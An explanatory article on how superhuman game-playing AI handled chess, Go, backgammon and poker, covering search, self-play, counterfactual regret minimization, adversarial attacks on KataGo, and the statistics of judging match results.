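# Which game assumptions superhuman AI has already dropped, from chess to Diplomacy

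## What chess assumes, and what counts as dropping an assumption

Games suit artificial intelligence (AI) research because their rules are short, the winner is clear, and programs can be measured against strong human players. Chess was the standard test for decades, until IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol at Go, an older board game with far more possible positions. Researchers have since built strong programs for poker, Stratego, StarCraft and Diplomacy.

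Those later games differ from chess in kind as well as in size. In chess, two opposing players take turns, both see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the rules specify exactly what each move does. Hardly any contests outside board games have all of these properties. In a price war, for example, many firms act at once on private information, and no rulebook specifies what their actions will do. A program's strength at chess is therefore little evidence of how it would do in such contests unless we know which of these properties it depended on.

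### The parts of a game

Game theorists describe a game by listing its parts. John von Neumann gave an early version of the list in 1928 and Harold Kuhn the general one in 1953. In a form suited to computer play, the parts are:

- the players, numbered 1 to *n*;
- the states, where a state *s* contains everything about the present situation that can affect what happens later;
- the legal moves open to whoever must act in *s*;
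- the chance events, such as dice rolls, which no player controls and which have fixed probabilities;
- the observations, meaning what each player sees of *s*;
- the transition rule *T*, which gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) once a player has moved;
- the payoffs, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, which each player receives when the game ends.

A player's policy is the rule that turns what the player has seen so far into a choice of move, or into a probability for each move.

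Filling in this list for chess gives its assumptions. There are two players, and each observes the entire state, so the game has perfect information. There are no chance events, so *T* always returns exactly one next state. One player acts at a time. The payoffs are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 0 at the end of every game, which makes chess zero-sum. Go shares all these assumptions. In both games the state includes some history as well as the board position, because chess players must remember whether a king has moved and most Go rules forbid a return to an earlier position. This history is public, so both games still have perfect information.

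Two further assumptions are that the players know all the rules and that a simulator is available, meaning a program that applies the rules exactly and very fast. A programmer can write one for chess because the rules fix the outcome of every move. Knowing a game's rules is not always enough to build a simulator. The laws of football, for example, do not determine where a kicked ball will land.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* uses a similar list to classify the environments an AI system may face: fully or partially observable, one agent or several, deterministic or not, episodic or sequential, static or dynamic, discrete or continuous, known or unknown. Chess is the easy case on most of these, though it has a second agent and each move affects all the later ones. Their list covers any task, including those with no opponent, but a list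 for games needs separate entries for the zero-sum condition and the exact simulator because so much of the method depends on them.

These assumptions let one equation define perfect play. Let *V*(*s*) be the result for player 1 if both sides play perfectly from state *s*. Then *V*(*s*) is the largest value of *V*(*T*(*s*, *a*)) over the legal moves *a* when player 1 is to move, and the smallest when player 2 is. A computer could in principle work backwards from finished games to find the value of every position and so determine perfect play. Perfect information means the current state *s* is known. Because the game is zero-sum, one number can represent both players' interests, and because turns alternate, each step is a maximum or a minimum. The equation fails when cards are hidden, because the value of a position then depends on what the opponent believes, and good play may require mixed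 strategies and bluffing. The equation holds in Go, but the game has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, too many for any program to work through, so programs have to approximate.

### Self-play and search

The most influential way of approximating combines self-play, in which a program learns from games against copies of itself, with search, in which it computes ahead from the current position before choosing a move. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) used both to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with no human games to study. At its centre is a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, together with an estimate of who will win. At first its weights are random and its answers worthless. Training then repeats a cycle:

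1. From the current position, the program walks down the tree of possible continuations. At each step it takes the move with the highest *Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*). Here *Q* is the average result found so far below that move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* and *n* count the visits to the position and to the move, and *c* is a constant. The *Q* term favours moves that have turned out well, and the other term favours plausible moves that the search has barely tried.
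2. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds that estimate to the averages along the path. AlphaZero made 800 such walks for every training move.
3. The program plays a move, choosing the much-visited ones more often, and then does the same for the other side until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit counts, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result.

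Search finds better moves than the network does alone. The network then learns to produce those moves without search, so the next search starts from a stronger network.

Self-play and search both need a way to compute what follows a move. Self-play uses it to carry a game forward and score the end. Search must also be able to return to an earlier position and try a different move, which no player can do in a real match. AlphaZero played about 44 million training games of chess. If a game lasts 100 moves, counting both sides, then 800 walks through the search tree per move come to about 3.5 trillion walks. A slow simulator would have made that training impractical. The simulator also had to be exact, or the program would have learned a slightly different game.

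### Dropped at play and dropped in training

Two tests therefore apply to any claim that an AI system has dropped an assumption of chess. The system has dropped the assumption at play if it plays well in a game where the assumption doesn't hold. It has dropped the assumption in training if it also learned without relying on the assumption.

Poker shows how the two come apart. At the table, a poker program sees its own cards and the bets, and nothing of the opponent's hand. If it wins anyway, it has dropped perfect information at play. In training, however, a simulator deals both hands, and the learning procedure can use both to work out what each alternative bet would have earned. The hidden cards are open to the training program, millions of times over. An exact copy of the game is still there too. (DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own stand-in for the transition rule to use in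 search, but its training games still came from an exact simulator.)

Passing the test at play is enough for anyone who only wants to beat people at poker. The test in training matters for contests that nobody can simulate. A firm, for example, cannot rerun a merger negotiation a million times while seeing the other side's lowest acceptable price.

### What counts as superhuman

A superhuman player is reliably better than the best human players in a fair match long enough to exclude luck. A human-level player is as good as strong human players but has not been shown to be better than the best. Famous matches often don't meet the superhuman standard, mostly because they were too short.

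If two players are equally strong and draws are impossible, the share of games that one of them wins will fall within about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*) of one half 95 times in 100, where *n* is the number of games. That margin is 3 percentage points for 1,000 games and 44 for five. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes a program for the competition card game Legends of Code and Magic. Because of the 3-point margin, 1,000 games could not confirm a slight edge over a rival program, so the developers fixed a larger number in advance.

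Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It ran on an IBM computer with 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips, and searched well over 100 million positions a second. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists it among the systems that surpassed the highest human level, as most accounts do. By the standard above, the match shows less than that, because in three decisive games between equals, each side has a 50% chance of winning at least two. Deep Blue was certainly human-level, but later chess engines, running on ordinary computers, put the superiority of machines beyond argument.

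AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 is stronger but still thin evidence, because an equal player would do at least that well 19% of the time. AlphaGo had learned first from human games and then from self-play, and it ran on 48 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks. In 2017 an improved version beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0. An equal player would win at least seven of the eight games across both matches about 4% of the time. The improved version had also won 60 fast online games in a row against professionals.

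AlphaZero never played a match against a leading human, so the evidence that it is superhuman comes from its matches against other programs. In 2017 it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess engines and far stronger than any human player. Critics objected that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, and DeepMind responded with a 1,000-game match, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. In Go it beat AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that had won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. AlphaZero used about 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games but needed only four to play a match. It overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training.

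Go also has direct evidence from a long enough series of games against humans. ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. If the two sides were evenly matched, that would happen about once in a million attempts. KataGo, a free program that programmer David Wu published in 2019, beat ELF OpenGo and has improved a great deal since.

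### The present gap in Go

The most recent measure of the gap between people and machines at Go is a three-game series played in Seoul in July 2026 between Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, and the program KataGo. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), people can no longer compete with the best programs on equal terms, so the organisers gave Shin a handicap and a time advantage to make the two sides' chances roughly equal. Shin put two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, a head start worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours a game plus a 30-second overtime period. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, and could not compute while Shin was thinking.

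Shin lost the first game, then won the next by 4½ points and the last by 11½ (이, 2026, *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*, Ilgan Sports). In the last game he avoided fights and built territory, and the computer's estimate of his chances of winning never fell below 99%. The result was a surprise because KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten professionals in earlier two-stone games (观察者网, 2026, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*).

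Humans still cannot compete with the best AI at Go on even terms. A 2–1 result is what one would expect if the handicap and the difference in thinking time had made the match even. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the best estimate is that KataGo, running on a few consumer graphics cards with seconds to think, is about two stones stronger than the best human with hours. The gap would presumably be wider with equal time.

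### Average strength and worst-case strength

All of these results measure average strength, which is how well a program does against opponents who are trying to play well. Worst-case strength is how well it does against an opponent built to exploit that particular program. In two-player zero-sum games, the exact measure of worst-case strength is exploitability, defined as the result a player could guarantee with perfect play minus what the player's actual policy earns against the most damaging reply. Exploitability is zero for a policy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Nobody can compute exploitability for Go, but if an opponent consistently beats a program, the program's exploitability must be large.

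In self-play, a program faces an opponent that punishes its mistakes, and idealised versions of the method converge to a Nash equilibrium. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether self-play had removed exploitable mistakes from KataGo. They trained an adversary with a variation on AlphaZero's method. The adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. During search, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it could not inspect the network's weights.

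The researchers' first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while the scoring rules still favoured the adversary. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games, so they trained another one.

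The new adversary exploits a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network misjudges such shapes badly. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses just before the capture, often only one move before. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. It is otherwise a poor Go player and loses to amateurs.

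People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. Four years later the world's best player, playing without the trick, needed a two-stone head start to win a series against KataGo, so no single rating can account for both results.

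Wu began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from ring positions. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against a network from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined later versions of this defence and built two more. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Newly trained adversaries got through every time:

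| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | "Gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
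| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Blocking a known attack was easy, and deeper search helped. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the retrained attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when its opponent searched 4,096 positions. But that attacker had used less than 5% of the defender's training computation, and a defence that can be undone with so little computation is weak. The vision transformer's failure rules out the type of network as the cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program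 that only plays its equal may never come across the positions it misjudges. They suggest that training methods from poker and Stratego, which aim at an equilibrium more directly, might hold up better. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has continued training since.

Go may be an unusually bad case, but the card-game results in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* support the same conclusion. Programs that were closely matched head to head were 28 percentage points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it, though the comparison uses only one training run against each program.

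## Chance and hidden cards in backgammon and poker

Backgammon and poker both involve luck, but only poker involves hidden information. Backgammon players roll the dice in the open, while poker players hold cards their opponents can't see. Backgammon is therefore a game of perfect information, like chess, and drops only the assumption that there are no chance events. Poker also drops perfect information, which turned out to be much harder for computers. A program was playing backgammon about as well as the best humans in the early 1990s, before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but no program beat the best players of no-limit poker until 2017.

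### Averaging over the dice

Chance with known probabilities needs only a small addition to the equation for perfect play. When a player is to move, the value of a position is still the largest or smallest value among the positions that can follow. When the dice are about to fall, it is the average over the possible rolls:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*d*) · *V*(*s*, *d*)

Here *d* is a roll, *p*(*d*) is its probability, and *V*(*s*, *d*) is the value of the position after that roll. Two dice have 21 distinct results: six doubles, with probability 1/36 each, and fifteen other combinations, with probability 2/36 each.

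Suppose a backgammon move leaves a piece exposed, and the opponent has an 11/36 chance of a roll that hits it. If the player wins 40% of games after a hit and 70% otherwise, the move wins 11/36 × 40% + 25/36 × 70%, or about 61%, of games. A program can do the same calculation for every other legal move and play the best one. It doesn't need a mixed strategy because it has no hidden information to protect.

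Averaging over dice rolls makes deep search slow. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, puts the number of legal moves at about 20 for each roll, which gives several hundred continuations per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Searching two turns ahead means considering more than 100,000 continuations in backgammon and about 1,000 in chess. Backgammon programs therefore had to judge positions well without looking far ahead.

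### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon to test whether a neural network could learn to judge backgammon positions from self-play. The network estimates the probability of each result from a given position. To choose a move, the program scores every position it can reach with the current roll and picks the best.

Its learning method, temporal-difference learning, adjusts each prediction towards the one that follows it. If the network rates a position at 60% and rates the position one turn later at 50%, the earlier estimate was probably too high. After each turn *t*, the network's weights *w* change by

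Δ*w* = *α* · (*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) · Σₖ *λ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇*Y*ₖ

where *Y*ₜ is the prediction at turn *t*, *α* is a small step size, and ∇*Y*ₖ is the change in the weights that would most increase the prediction made at turn *k*. The sum runs over all turns so far. The constant *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a surprise now corrects the predictions from earlier in the game. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of *Y*ₜ₊₁.

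The network started with random weights, so its play was random too. Early games could last thousands of turns, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. After a few thousand games the network had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own, and after tens of thousands it had learned subtler ideas. A network given only the raw board position and trained on 200,000 games matched Neurogammon, an earlier program Tesauro had trained on the games of human experts. To improve the network further, Tesauro added hand-designed descriptions of the position, such as the strength of a blockade. Later versions could also search two turns deep.

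| Version | Training games | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | Lost by 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | Several top players, in exhibition games | Lost by 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Bill Robertie | Lost by 1 point in 40 games |

Robertie and Magriel were both former world champions. The program used little computing power even for its time. According to Tech Monitor, it ran on a single IBM workstation that could play about 300,000 games a month. At that speed, version 2.1's training would have taken five months.

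TD-Gammon dropped the no-chance assumption in training as well as in play, since it learned from games with dice. Tesauro thought the dice helped it learn. They forced the program into a wide variety of positions and ensured that games between random players eventually ended. They also make the chance of winning change smoothly between similar positions, which is easier for a network to learn than the abrupt wins and losses of chess. Tesauro warned that without dice, a self-taught program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself. Nearly thirty years later, the ring attack on KataGo exposed a similar blind spot.

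### What luck costs in evaluation

Good players lose many backgammon games to bad rolls, so a real advantage may amount to winning only 55% of the time. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting that advantage, and accepts a 5% risk of declaring an equal player better. The number of games required is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]²

which is about 620. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. For a player who wins 52% of games, the number rises to about 3,900.

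TD-Gammon's last test was a 40-game match, which it lost to Robertie by one point. In a match that short, a player who truly wins 55% of games has only about one chance in seven of winning enough of them to show it, so the result is consistent with either side being clearly better. Tesauro acknowledged that matches against people were too short to give precise results.

Experts had a better tool, the rollout, which measures the quality of a single decision. A computer plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. Kit Woolsey, then the third-ranked player in the world, applied rollouts to the hard decisions in dozens of TD-Gammon's games and concluded that its positional judgement was "far better than mine", though its technique in some endgames was weaker. Robertie thought version 2.1 would be the favourite against any human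 in a long session. Tournament players also changed how they played three opening rolls after TD-Gammon's rollouts showed that the move that had been standard for thirty years was inferior.

TD-Gammon was human-level by the definition used here. The expert opinions suggest it may have been slightly better, but nobody played a match to settle the question. Stronger programs of the same kind followed, and serious players now use them to grade their mistakes.

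### A bluffing game

Hidden information causes a different problem, which a very small game can show. The pot starts with 1 unit. The bettor is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one, and only the bettor knows which. The caller's hand beats the weak hand and loses to the strong one. The bettor may check or bet 1 more unit. After a check, the higher hand wins the pot. After a bet, the caller may fold, which gives the bettor the pot, or call by adding 1 unit, and then the higher hand wins the pot.

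A player with a strong hand should always bet, because checking wins 1, while betting wins 1 if the caller folds and 2 if the caller calls. With a weak hand, checking wins nothing, and betting wins 1 if the caller folds but loses 1 if the caller calls.

No fixed rule for playing weak hands works well. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller can fold to every bet, and the bettor averages 0.5. If the bettor always bluffs, the caller can call every time, so the bettor wins 2 with strong hands and loses 1 with weak ones, again averaging 0.5.

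The bettor does better by bluffing with a probability *b* that makes calling and folding equally good for the caller. The bettor always bets strong hands and bets weak hands, which are equally common, with probability *b*. A call wins 2 against a bluff and loses 1 against a strong hand, so calling breaks even when 2*b* = 1. The bettor should therefore bluff with half the weak hands. The caller should call with a probability *c* that makes bluffing break even. A bluff earns (1 − *c*) − *c* on average, which is zero when *c* is one half.

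These two policies form a Nash equilibrium. Strong hands earn 1.5 on average, weak hands earn 0, and the bettor expects 0.75 of the pot. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the formula for other pots. If the pot is *K*, the bet is 1 and the bettor is strong with probability *P*, the bettor should bluff with a fraction *P* / [(1 + *K*)(1 − *P*)] of the weak hands, and the caller should call with probability *K* / (1 + *K*). (For the bluffing fraction to make sense, it cannot exceed 1.)

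### Why hidden cards break ordinary search

A chess program needs only the current position and what can follow from it, not how the game got there. The caller in the bluffing game cannot reason that way, even with perfect knowledge of how the bettor plays.

Suppose the caller sees a bet and correctly works out that two-thirds of such bets come from strong hands and one-third from bluffs. Calling then earns 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, the same as folding. A search from this point would rate the two equally and might settle on always folding. The bettor could then bluff with every weak hand and win the pot every time. The right calling rate depends on what the bettor would do if the caller played differently, which a search ignores if it treats the bettor's earlier play as fixed. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), solving part of a game on its own is sound in chess, but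 with hidden information it has no such guarantee and in practice yields highly exploitable policies, even when it starts from the hand probabilities that optimal play produces.

In a game with hidden information, the best strategy can also depend on parts of the game that are never reached. Brown and Sandholm (2017) show this in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* with a game called Coin Toss. Player 1 alone sees how a coin lands, then either sells it or plays on. On average, selling earns $0.50 if the coin shows heads and loses $0.50 if it shows tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

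Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. Playing on then earns player 1 the same amount as selling, $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails. If the two selling prices were swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage is unchanged. A program therefore could not find the right strategy by examining only the guessing stage.

The obvious repair is to solve the whole game in advance, which requires a method that can find an equilibrium in very large games.

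### Counterfactual regret minimization

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, University of Alberta, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind most strong poker programs since. The method works on information sets, each of which groups all the states that look the same to the player who must act. In poker, the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far define the set. Because the player cannot tell these states apart, the policy must be the same in all of them.

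For each information set and each action *a*, the program keeps a running total *R*(*I*, *a*), called the regret. It measures how much better the player would have done by always choosing *a* there. All regrets start at zero and the policy starts out random. The program then repeats these steps:

1. For each information set, work out *u*(*I*, *a*), the average payoff from taking action *a* there and following the current policy afterwards, and *u*(*I*), the average payoff from following the current policy throughout.
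2. Add the difference to the regret: *R*(*I*, *a*) ← *R*(*I*, *a*) + *q*(*I*) · [*u*(*I*, *a*) − *u*(*I*)]. The weight *q*(*I*) is the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to *I* if the player were trying to get there.
3. Set any negative regrets aside and choose each action next time in proportion to its positive regret. If action *a* has regret 3 and action *b* has regret 1, play *a* 75% of the time. If no regret is positive, choose at random with equal probabilities.
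4. Keep an average of the policies from all rounds. This average is the final answer.

The bluffing game shows why the average matters. The caller starts by calling half the time. In the first round the bettor bets half of all hands regardless of strength, so calling looks profitable, and in the second round the caller calls every bet. Bluffing now loses money, so the bettor stops bluffing in the third round. The caller then faces only strong hands, begins to fold, and by the fifth round folds every time. By the seventh round the bettor is bluffing again, with two-thirds of weak hands. The policies keep cycling, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which the bettor bluffs with half of weak hands and the caller calls half the time.

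Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this happens in any two-player zero-sum game in which players remember what they have seen. If each player's average regret per round is below *ε*, no opponent can gain more than 2*ε* against the average policies. After *T* rounds, the bound on regret is proportional to 1/√*T*, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof doesn't extend to six-player poker, which the program Pluribus later played.

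The training program uses both players' cards to compute these payoffs. Like every poker program described here, this one therefore relies on perfect information during training but not during play.

Memory limited the method, because it stores a number for every action in every information set. Zinkevich and colleagues applied it to two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages. Players bet before the shared cards appear and after each stage. They may fold, call or raise, and if nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. The researchers grouped similar hands, which cut the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ to 57 million. Two billion rounds took less than 14 days on four processors. The result was close to an equilibrium of the simplified game, but there was no guarantee of how well it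 would perform in the full game.

### Cepheus

In 2015 the Alberta group removed the simplification. Their program Cepheus came close enough to perfect play in two-player limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, that the group declared the game "essentially" solved.

The program used a variant called CFR+, which resets any negative regret to zero. In the original method, an action that has done badly for a long time accumulates a large negative regret, which must rise above zero before the policy tries the action again. With CFR+, the policy can try the action again as soon as it proves useful. The program ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, or about 900 core-years, and went through the whole game 1,579 times. Compression reduced the storage from 262 terabytes to about 11.

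Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on this scale, and a professional hopes to win about 50 from weaker opponents. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986, so even an opponent who knew its policy perfectly could win only about one thousandth of a big blind per hand.

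The researchers chose a threshold of 1 thousandth of a big blind per hand by imagining someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After those 61 million hands, a perfect opponent with an edge of that size would still have a 1-in-20 chance of being behind through bad luck. Ordinary matches can reliably detect only much larger edges. With the researchers' standard deviation of five big blinds per hand, a tester would need about 62,000 hands for an 80% chance of detecting a professional's usual edge of 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

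No other program in this record has had its worst-case strength in the full game measured so precisely. Head-to-head results could not replace this measurement, as earlier poker programs showed. The best entries in the annual computer competition beat one another by tiny margins but differed greatly in exploitability, and in 2009 one of the Alberta group's programs improved in matches but became more exploitable.

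Cepheus plays so close to perfectly that no human could have more than a negligible long-run advantage over it. It is less clear how much it would win from a top specialist, because no long match tested that. It did play 3.6 million hands against visitors to its website, and won 0.087 big blinds per hand against the strongest fifth of regular visitors.

### DeepStack

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to everything they have. The two-player version used in research has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so no computer could visit them all. Until 2016, the standard approach was to solve a much smaller game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, then round each real bet to the nearest allowed size.

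This approach worked badly. In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to a team of professionals by an average of 0.091 big blinds per hand over 80,000 hands. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that four other programs of this type could each lose more than three big blinds per hand to an opponent designed to exploit them, over four times what they would lose by folding every hand.

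DeepStack, built by the University of Alberta with two universities in Prague, brought back search during play. Each time it must act, it solves the next part of the game afresh. To do so safely, it keeps two lists. One gives the probability that DeepStack holds each possible hand, given its play so far. The other estimates how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand they might hold. While solving, the program lets the imaginary opponent take the listed amount instead of playing on. If a new policy let some hand win more than its listed amount, the opponent would play on with that hand, immediately exposing the flaw.

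In Brown and Sandholm's Coin Toss example, player 2 starts with a rough policy under which player 1 would play on 75% of the time with heads and 50% of the time with tails. Heads is then more likely whenever player 1 plays on, so a naive solver would guess heads every time. Player 1 could respond by selling with every heads and playing on with every tails, for an average of $0.75. The safe method rules out always guessing heads because that would raise player 1's winnings with tails to $1, from $0.50 under the rough policy.

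DeepStack still could not search from an early decision to the end of the hand. It searched a few actions ahead and then used a neural network to estimate the value of what followed, much as AlphaZero does. This estimate is harder in poker than in AlphaZero's games, where the position alone is enough. The value of a poker hand depends on what both players might be holding, so DeepStack's network took both sets of hand probabilities, the shared cards and the size of the pot, and returned a value for every possible hand. The researchers trained it on 11 million randomly generated situations that they had already solved. During play, DeepStack made each decision in under five seconds on one consumer graphics card.

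The theory guarantees that DeepStack plays close to an equilibrium if its network is accurate and it computes for long enough. To play at normal speed, DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes, so the guarantee does not apply. The exploiting program that had beaten earlier poker programs found no way to beat DeepStack, but it checks only for fairly simple weaknesses.

In November and December 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 0.492 big blinds per hand. The researchers reduced the effect of luck by subtracting the estimated value of lucky cards and of DeepStack's own random choices. This cut the standard deviation by 85%, so each hand provided as much statistical evidence as about 44 uncorrected hands. The corrected margin was 0.486 big blinds per hand, over 20 standard deviations above zero.

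DeepStack clearly beat these opponents, but they may not have been the best available. Only 11 of the 33 finished the requested 3,000 hands, and only the top three won prizes, with C$5,000 for first place. Brown and Sandholm, who were building a rival program, objected that the players did not specialize in two-player no-limit poker and that no one had shown that DeepStack could beat earlier leading programs. DeepStack was still the first program to beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker, and its play was at least human-level.

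### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm's program, Libratus, played four leading specialists in January 2017. Their paper *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes the program's three parts.

Before the match, Libratus computed the blueprint, a policy for the whole game. It did this by solving a simplified game with about 10¹² decision points, using a faster form of counterfactual regret minimization that samples hands and often skips unpromising actions. The simplified game kept every hand distinct in the first two betting rounds but sorted the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last round into 1.25 million groups. Libratus followed the blueprint in the early rounds, where the simplification did little harm.

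By the third betting round, Libratus had switched to subgame solving, computing a new policy for the rest of the game. It treated every hand as distinct, included more bet sizes, and used the blueprint only to estimate the opponent's expected winnings with each hand. As in DeepStack, the imaginary opponent in the calculation could take the estimated amount instead of playing on. When an opponent bet an unexpected amount, Libratus solved the remaining game again with the actual bet included.

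Brown and Sandholm tested the approach on poker variants small enough to measure exploitability exactly. Here "unsafe" solving means trusting that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far:

| Exploitability (thousandths of a big blind per hand) | Blueprint only | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round hold'em | 91.3 | 5.5 | 22.6 |
| Large two-round hold'em | 41.3 | 397 | 9.8 |
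| Three-round hold'em | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Safe solving helped every time, while unsafe solving was sometimes excellent but once almost ten times worse than no solving. Libratus still used the unsafe method once per hand, when it first reached the third round, because that method often works well and needs less preparation. In a separate test of unexpected bets, rounding them to a familiar size left an exploitability of 1,465, and solving again with the real bet reduced it to 119.

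The remaining part of Libratus worked overnight. In the early betting rounds, the program rounded unexpected bets to nearby sizes in its blueprint, and the professionals spent the match looking for sizes that it handled badly. Each night it picked about three of the opponents' most common bet sizes that were far from any in the blueprint and computed proper responses to them. It made little attempt to model the opponents' mistakes, since a policy aimed at one opponent's weaknesses creates weaknesses of its own.

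Much of Libratus's strength came from search. Using only its precomputed blueprint strategy against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, it lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With subgame solving, it won by 63, with a margin of error of 28.

Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days at a Pittsburgh casino, for a share of $200,000, most of which depended on how well they did. Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand and beat each player individually. *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017) puts its total winnings at more than $1.8 million in chips.

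If hands were independent, an equal player would produce a result this extreme about 2 times in 10,000, but they were not quite independent because both sides adapted during the match. The size of the lead is less certain, since the reported significance implies a 95% range of roughly 70 to 225 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Even the bottom of that range is more than a professional hopes to win from weaker players, and these opponents were specialists ranked in the top ten. Libratus is therefore the first clearly superhuman player of a large game with hidden information.

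### Libratus's computing

Sources give either 15 million or 25 million core hours for Libratus because they count different things. A core hour is one processor core running for an hour. As the match was starting, Feldman (2017) reported in *Bridges Supercomputer Used to Build AI Model for Beating Humans at Poker* that building Libratus had taken 15 million. *Life Isn’t Chess*, from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, which supplied the machine, also gives 15 million, for two months of developing the program's strategies.

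The figure of 25 million covers the whole project. Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus*, divide it up approximately:

| Purpose | Core hours |
|---|---|
| Exploratory experiments and evaluation | 13 million |
| Blueprint | 6 million |
| Subgame solving | 3 million |
| Overnight repair | 3 million |

The player that won the match used about 12 million core hours, including the blueprint, and the research needed to design it used slightly more. By this breakdown, computing during play and at night took only about 6 million of the 25 million total, though a news report in Communications of the ACM attributes all 25 million to those two uses. Claudico had used 2 to 3 million, and Cepheus about 8 million to solve a far smaller game almost exactly. DeepStack had shown that a single graphics card was enough to play each hand, though against weaker opposition.

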